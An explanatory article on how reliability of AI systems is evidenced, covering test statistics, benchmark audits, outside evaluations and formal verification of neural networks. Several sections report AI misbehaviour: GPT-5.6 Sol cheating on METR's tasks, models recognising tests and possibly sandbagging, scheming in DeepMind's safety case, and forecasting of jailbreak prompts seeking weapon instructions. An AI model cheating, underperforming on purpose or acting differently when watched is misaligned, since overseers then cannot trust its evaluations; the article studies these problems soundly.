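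Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers. The figure is corrected for human crashes that go unreported, which make up around a third of injury crashes according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by law and publishes the data for others to check.

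The results apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. They exclude motorways, and the cities get almost no snow. They also combine many software versions, so they describe the service's record better than they describe the version now on the road.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule depends on several assumptions that often fail for AI systems. One is that the tests are a random sample of real use. If the invoice network passed a million tests drawn from the archive, the rule would put its failure rate below three in a million, but only for invoices like those in the archive. If one invoice in 100 next year comes from Switzerland with an apostrophe in the amount, and the network misreads these, the actual failure rate will be about 1 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and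 that engineers had no way to calculate one site's figure from another's. The assumption is harder to meet for AI systems that answer the public, because some users deliberately search for inputs that make them fail.

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is correct only if the tests are independent, which the clustered answers in Humanity's First Exam were not. Suppose the company's 3,000 tests are 300 invoices photographed ten times each, and the network always treats all ten photographs of an invoice alike. The company then has 300 independent tests, and can claim only that the network fails less than once in 100 uses. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence. Their model includes a separate probability that one failure directly follows another, and accounts for how confident an assessor is that the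 tests are correlated.

The bound holds only if the test oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them, a clean run limits only the rate of detectable failures, so the bound on the true failure rate doubles to 6/n. Planting known faults is one way to estimate the share that a test detects. If an error in the answer key matches the system's mistake, as with the clerks who typed amounts before tax, even a million clean tests put no limit on failures of that kind.

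The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a developer can't easily argue that an update affected only one small part. If the invoice company processes 10,000 invoices a month and retrains its network every month, no version's record will support a claim of a failure rate below three in 10,000.

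A developer may also repair each failure and rerun the same 3,000 tests until the network passes them all. The 3/n rule then applies only to new tests, because the developer kept changing the network until it passed the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

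Finally, the system has to behave the same way in tests as in use. A multiplying circuit does, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. If it is then more careful, passing the tests is weak evidence of how often it fails on tasks it treats as real.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, although a developer usually knows something about a system beforehand, such as how similar systems performed. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior, but after a run with no failures the result depends heavily on the prior.

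Suppose that before testing, the developer sees a 50 per cent chance that the invoice network has no fault and a 50 per cent chance that it has one, with every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. The 3,000 clean tests then raise the probability of no fault from 50 to 99.97 per cent. But if the only possible fault is one that affects one invoice in 10,000, the same tests raise the probability only to 57 per cent, because a network with that fault would pass all 3,000 tests about 74 per cent of the time. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, unjustified assumptions in the prior can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

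It instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor gives only a partial statement of prior knowledge. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

For example, the developer wants to show that the network fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and has good reason to be 80 per cent confident beforehand that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits puts the whole 80 per cent at exactly one in 10,000. It puts the other 20 per cent just above one in 1,000, where the network would be too unreliable but as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tests, the odds that the network meets the target are

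(0.8/0.2) × (0.9999/0.999)^n.

Reaching 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 1,730 clean tests, compared with 3,000 under the simple rule. If the developer starts with 90 per cent confidence, 830 tests are enough. Starting from 50 per cent takes about 3,270, slightly more than the simple rule. The comparison is rough because 95 per cent means something different in each method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that high prior confidence could make the testing needed for driverless cars feasible.

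The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on the prior confidence. A developer who starts 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000 needs no tests. If that confidence comes from good scores on the archive, it doesn't apply to Swiss invoices, and more tests from the archive won't expose the mistake. The method is reliable only where the assessor can justify the prior confidence with evidence about the conditions in which people will use the system.

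Researchers have extended the method to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that reuses evidence from before a software update, on the assumption that the update was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which a developer limits the risk at first and accepts more as the record of safe driving grows. Staged deployment seems easier to apply to neural networks, because it is hard to know that retraining has improved a network in every respect that matters.

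### Forecasting failures that no test produced

All these methods record each test as a pass or a failure, so a test the system nearly failed counts the same as one it passed easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, uses these near-failures to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

Because its replies vary, a language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. A message's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure it by collecting many replies to the same message. If the behaviour is writing a specific harmful sentence, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never writes the sentence.

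Larger samples of messages tend to contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a pattern. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest message in a sample, then −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor every time the sample becomes ten times larger. With invented figures in which it halves each time:

| Messages in the sample | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the riskiest message |
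|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 messages once would almost certainly see no failure, but could use the first two rows to predict the other two. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten riskiest messages in the sample.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 messages for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making it. They then used small samples of these messages to forecast the highest probability that any one message in a much larger set would succeed. They did this for several Claude models, since replaced by newer versions. When they used 900 messages to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the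 true value. Forecasts that are too low matter most, because they make a system look safer than it is. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the messages instead of just the riskiest.

Across those settings, the predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 2 percentage points. The researchers also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 actual replies to each message. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest message would succeed more than half the time.

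The total risk can be high even if no single message is very risky. If a million users each send a message with a one in a million chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets such a reply. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. When they started from 1,000 messages, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The forecasts require messages in real use to come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, and they point out that people trying to misuse a model may change their approach when it refuses. They also tested the method only on samples up to about 1,000 times larger than the original, whereas going from 1,000 messages to a billion would extend the pattern by a factor of a million. The forecast depends on just ten messages, so a few unusual ones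 can distort it. The sample may also be too small to contain the kind of message that matters most.

The method would miss the invoice network's misreading of apostrophes, because the riskiest invoices in the archive contain no apostrophes. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the forecasts on a system already in use, so that they include new kinds of input as these arrive. The company might then notice the Swiss invoices, though possibly only after the network had underpaid one.

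## Audits of the tests and outside reviews of developers' claims

Calculations based on passed tests assume that the tests score answers correctly and measure the ability the developer cares about. Since late 2025, several groups have checked these assumptions for well-known benchmarks (published sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method) and found many faulty questions. One organisation had to correct or remove 42 per cent of the problems in its own benchmark.

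### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

A benchmark for reasoning has construct validity if a high score on it is good evidence that a model can reason. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examined how carefully benchmark designers establish this. The researchers narrowed down 46,114 conference papers by keyword and with a language model. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

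Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used error margins or statistical tests to compare results. A score of 80 per cent on a benchmark of 500 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 points, so without such a calculation a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is meaningful. Of the papers, 53.4 per cent gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. About 39 per cent chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. The invoice company made a similar mistake when it took all its test invoices from its own archive.

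The review assessed benchmark design and did not check individual questions, so it can't show how many answer keys are wrong or whether scores are too high or too low. The experts' judgements were also partly subjective. When a second expert read 46 of the papers, agreement between the two readers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Searching for faulty questions

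Checking individual questions takes a lot of expert time. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, for example, has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistics to decide which questions experts should read first. They assumed that models that do well overall also tend to do better on each question. If the strong models mostly get a question wrong and the weak ones get it right, the question or its answer key may be at fault.

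They assume that each model has a single ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

If a model's probability of answering correctly rises with its ability, θ, on every question, then across many models success on one question should never correlate negatively with success on another. Truong and colleagues calculated these correlations for nine benchmarks, and experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 per cent of those 50 questions had real flaws. Because that figure covers only suspicious questions, it does not show how common flaws are in the whole benchmark.

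Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news item from the researchers' own university, reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks, out of thousands, are invalid. The researchers' paper instead says that about 5 per cent of the questions in a single benchmark, the school mathematics set GSM8K, are invalid, and credits this estimate to earlier work.

Even for GSM8K, the share of faulty questions depends on what counts as a fault. The labels that Truong and colleagues took from the earlier work mark 88 of 997 questions (nearly 9 per cent) as invalid, but they cover only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When the researchers also counted grading mistakes, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all because the automatic grader had rejected correct answers. For one question, it accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong.

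Such mistakes lower some models' scores more than others'. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the revision and the second-highest after it. Other faults raise scores. The safety benchmark AIR-Bench includes a prompt, written in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman), to test whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored higher.

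The method can also flag a sound question that measures a different ability from the rest. It can't reveal a mistake that all the models share with the answer key, which would happen if invoice readers were trained on the clerks' pre-tax amounts.

### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a defect and changes the code. It solves the problem if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and discarding the poor ones. Developers then used it widely to report progress.

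In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests check for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8 per cent of the audited problems, the tests checked for additional functions that the model had not been asked to provide.

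The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If a model could not pass any of these without inside knowledge, the highest score it could earn honestly would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and some of this apparent slowdown may have come from the benchmark. The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept bad repairs, because it looked at problems that a model often failed, and such tests produce passes.

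OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither review covered the unflagged tasks, so both would have missed any faults in them.

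The audit of SWE-bench Pro found that some tests were too strict and others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

The engineers judged 65.9 per cent of the tasks sound, so the model with the top score, 80.3 per cent, must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4 per cent of the benchmark. Even if it passed every task with lax tests, it must also have passed some where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers before.

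### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with support from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which Epoch AI has kept unpublished. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, after people had checked the flagged problems, its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42 per cent. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

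*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the corrections raised every model's score and left the ranking broadly intact. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise says the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. But when the same model scores higher on the new version, the rise comes from the corrected problems.

Errors of this kind are hard to find because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. Few people can check the answer key, and until recently no model could. Now, when a strong model disagrees with the key, that is a good reason to recheck the key. But this comparison won't reveal a mistake that the model and the key share.

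Most of the errors these audits found had made models look worse than they were. This gives little reason to rely on a passed test, because auditors tend to look for errors where models fail.

### Test questions in the training data

Scores can also be too high because a model has already seen the questions. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. This is called leakage or contamination, and it can be unintentional. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's problems without having seen the answers, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. If it remembers all those answers and solves 60 per cent of the remaining problems, it will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 per cent.

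OpenAI noticed leakage in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Those problems account for about six percentage points of the benchmark score. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

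OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each of the three reproduced the human repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification code. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not what they would have scored if they hadn't.

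A more direct measurement is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare scores on the old and new questions. Bean and colleagues cite such an experiment on GSM8K, in which scores fell significantly on the new questions. Designers can also keep some questions private, or put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data.

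None of this prevents a slower kind of leakage. If developers keep the training methods that raise a benchmark score and drop the ones that don't, their models gradually become better suited to that benchmark, even if no model is trained on its questions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

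Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. The resulting rate is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can also show the model records of tests and of ordinary use and ask which is which. This measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. Neither method shows whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. To find that out, testers have to make the same situation look more or less like a test and see if the behaviour changes.

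Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs. By the 3/n rule, a developer could claim that it misbehaves fewer than three times in 1,000. If the model recognised 900 of the runs as tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the limit rises to three in 100. Even that limit may be too low, because the runs the model didn't recognise as tests may be the most ordinary ones, where it had little reason to misbehave.

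A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have otherwise. But it could also hide an unwanted tendency or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, either of which would make the result look reassuring. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, conclude from earlier experiments that a model that complies under one form of oversight may not comply under another, with different tools, incentives or monitoring. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because the model could recognise those too.

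### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It gives the model software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day or more, and calculates the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50 per cent. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated, by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

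Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. The table shows its success rate under different treatments of cheating, next to the actual estimates for Sol that R&D World reported.

| How the tester treats cheating | Success rate in the example | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | 11.3 hours |
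| Leaves those attempts out | 60% | 71 hours |
| As success | 80% | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense because the model has not done the task, though it might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to obtain a pass, which may be worrying but is not skill at software engineering. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that excluding the attempts removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR had given a range of 75 to 350 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

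METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the suite could not reliably measure a horizon of 71 or 270 hours even for a model that did not cheat. All three rules would also count any cheating that METR missed as success, so even 11.3 hours may be too high.

### A safety case under outside review

Developers increasingly combine their test results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who were not involved in building the model, examined this safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

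The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm even if it is misaligned. The evidence for the second premise is that the model did poorly on tasks designed to measure the two abilities.

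Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but found that it left important terms undefined. The case sets no threshold for severe harm, and "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. For their own analysis, the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

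They then looked for cases where severe harm required no exceptional stealth. In two such cases, a single bad change passed ordinary checks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

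The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Both failures were accidents, so nobody had to hide an intention. A model deliberately causing such a failure would need some stealth to make its change look innocent, but it's hard to see why it would need as much as the most skilled humans have, when an ordinary mistake got through without any. DeepMind supported this premise with a short passage arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers consider this an intuitive analogy and not evidence.

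The reviewers' objection to the second premise concerns how much the tests prove. They asked whether a model would be more likely to do poorly if it lacked an ability than if it had it. To take invented figures, suppose a model without the ability fails 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it fails half the time because the tests are too narrow or it deliberately underperforms. Failing would then raise the probability that the model lacks the ability only from 50 to about 66 per cent. The reviewers published no numbers of their own because they considered them too subjective and the tests too similar to one another.

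The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers add that in safety-critical industries, black-box tests alone are never enough for a high-risk decision. Engineers must also show that they followed a sound process in developing the system.

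Another problem is that the conclusion is short-lived. DeepMind applied it to the model's immediate successors for four months. The argument depends on models lacking context awareness and the ability to plan, but developers would be working to improve both during that time because they make a model more useful.

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. Its reviewers set out to find reasons the system might be unsafe. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. If it was only a research exercise, some of their complaints about missing documents are too harsh. In either case, it matters that a system can do badly on certain tasks and still have the ability being tested.

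DeepMind had a small part in the review. One of its researchers, Mary Phuong, clarified the main claim at the start, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues describe their paper as a first response and think later reviews could include several rounds of discussion with the developer.

### Access, payment and rules for outside evaluators

Evaluators who cooperate with a developer can see more than the published documents that Barrett's team worked from. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version that METR calls "railfree", along with the model's unedited reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR had accepted the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR discloses the condition, but readers can't know what the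 report would have contained without it.

Outside evaluators often have little time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days to assess the Astra model, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

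Money can also affect evaluators' independence. METR has said that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying the full cost of computing. It says it takes no other payment from them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That is much better access than a few days with a finished model, but Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. Neither company mentioned this conflict of interest in its press release.

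At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that no law anywhere required outside evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it for large developers. A developer can therefore still decide who evaluates its model, for how long and with what access.

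Evaluators make modest claims for their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a result applies outside the specific settings of the test. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Evaluators would have to test this again for each new model.

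## What mathematical proof can establish about a neural network

Outside evaluators, like developers, run a system on some inputs and infer how it will treat the rest. They cannot try every input, even when the inputs are tiny images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, big enough for one handwritten digit, can take 256^784 forms, or about 10^1888. There are too many to test even among images that look the same to a person. If each pixel of one image may keep its level of grey or move one level up or down, there are about 3^784 possible images, or 10^374.

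Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Dijkstra recommended this approach for ordinary programs. Verifying a neural network requires access to its weights, because the proof is calculated from them.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a stated size alters the label that the network gives to one particular image. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it through the scores that a network gives to the possible labels, of which it picks the highest. If x* is the original image and ε the largest permitted change, the verifier (the program that looks for the proof) has to show that

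score of the original label − score of any other label ≥ 0

for every image x within a distance ε of x*. In the most common version, this means every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how such a proof works. In the original "image", both inputs are 1, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network computes

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1),

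and answers "hold" if h1 − h2 is positive and "pay" otherwise. For the original image the score is 1, so the answer is "hold".

Both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so 2·x1 lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Subtracting x2 leaves a number between 0.7 and 1.3. This number is always positive, so h1 lies in the same range. The difference x2 − x1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and replacing negative values by zero puts h2 between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range, so the answer cannot change.

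### Why the bounds loosen and how verifiers tighten them

Interval bounds treat h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same inputs. This does no harm in the example, because h1 is lowest and h2 highest at the same point (x1 = 0.9, x2 = 1.1). But if the network added the two numbers and output "hold" whenever the sum exceeded 0.8, the intervals would guarantee only that the sum is at least 0.7, so the proof would fail even though the sum never falls below 0.9.

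In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer. For example, suppose two numbers can each vary over a range 0.2 wide, and every layer replaces them with their sum and their difference. After two layers, each number is twice its original value. After ten layers it is 32 times its original value, so its true range is 6.4 wide. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at every layer and gives 204.8, which is too loose to prove anything about the label.

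Verifiers tighten the bounds by keeping formulas instead of just end points and splitting the problem into cases. In the failed proof, if x2 is no larger than x1, then h2 is 0 and the sum is 2·x1 − x2, which is at least x1 and so at least 0.9. If x2 is larger, the sum is (2·x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1) = x1, which is also at least 0.9. The sum exceeds the threshold of 0.8 in both cases, so the answer is always "hold".

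Only h2 needed a split, because the number inside h1 is positive throughout. Every unit whose inner number can have either sign doubles the number of possible cases, so 100 such units give 2^100, or about 10^30. Verifiers avoid most of these with branch and bound. They calculate bounds that are quick to compute for a case, drop the case if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split it further. In the worst case, the work still becomes unmanageable. Szász and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

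### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. The organisers presented the latest results in Lisbon in July (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Thirteen tools competed. The main part had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The year before, 8 teams worked on 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

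The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or nearly 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) in the other 1,182. Its results on seven of the benchmarks show the range:

| What the network does | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice in given flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
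| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence's rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifies objects seen by an indoor robot | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies small photographs (100 categories) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
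| Classifies small photographs (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when no pixel changes by more than one level in 256 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifies large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every tested property of the largest network, VGGNet-16, but left 77 of 200 problems unsettled for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems alter only one pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark excludes problems that simple bounds could solve. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound.

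The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting cases. It proved 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of that gap is due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor, but much of it is due to the limits of what simple bounds can prove.

The 94 per cent success rate can't be generalised to all neural networks, because researchers propose the benchmarks with verifiers in mind and the participants vote on which ones belong in the main part. None of the benchmark networks generates text. Even small language models can have three to nine billion weights, at least twenty times as many as VGGNet-16.

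### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. The winner gave one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch false proofs. The benchmark hides counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers had removed most problems with findable counterexamples, so this benchmark was very unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT may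 be right about all 200, but ten of its answers on other benchmarks were marked incorrect.

As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues want each tool to write out its proof so that another program can check it. This would also be useful for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems in the main part with no answer marked as incorrect, but passing those tests does not prove that its answers are always correct.

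### Small neighbourhoods and missing specifications

Local robustness means that a network's label stays the same when the input changes slightly, whether or not the label is correct. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

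Konstantin Kaulen, a contributor to the competition, trained networks to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. When every colour value could change by up to 2 of its 256 levels, its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent of the pictures. In the remaining 11 per cent or so, the network classified the original correctly but misclassified some nearly identical picture. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, classified 57.2 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

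These neighbourhoods are very small compared with the changes that occur in use. The robot benchmark covers camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Turning a comma into an apostrophe alters a few pixels by much more than two levels, so a proof about an ordinary invoice wouldn't cover its Swiss equivalent. A verifier could also start from the Zürich invoice and prove that the network still decides "pay" after any slight change to the photograph. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that "pay" is the correct decision.

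A proof that the network reads invoices correctly would need a full definition of correct reading, which nobody can write. Anyone who had such a definition could use it to read invoices without the network. If the network accepted typed amounts, however, one could try to prove that it follows the payment rule. Given enough time, a good verifier would find the mistake at exactly €10,000, even if nobody had thought of that case.

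Some researchers use another network to supply the missing definition. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network generates a picture of a road scene with a vehicle at a stated distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the stated distance. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 problems and refuted it in 12. Such a proof covers only the pictures that the first network can generate, so it does not cover snowy roads if that network never generates snow.

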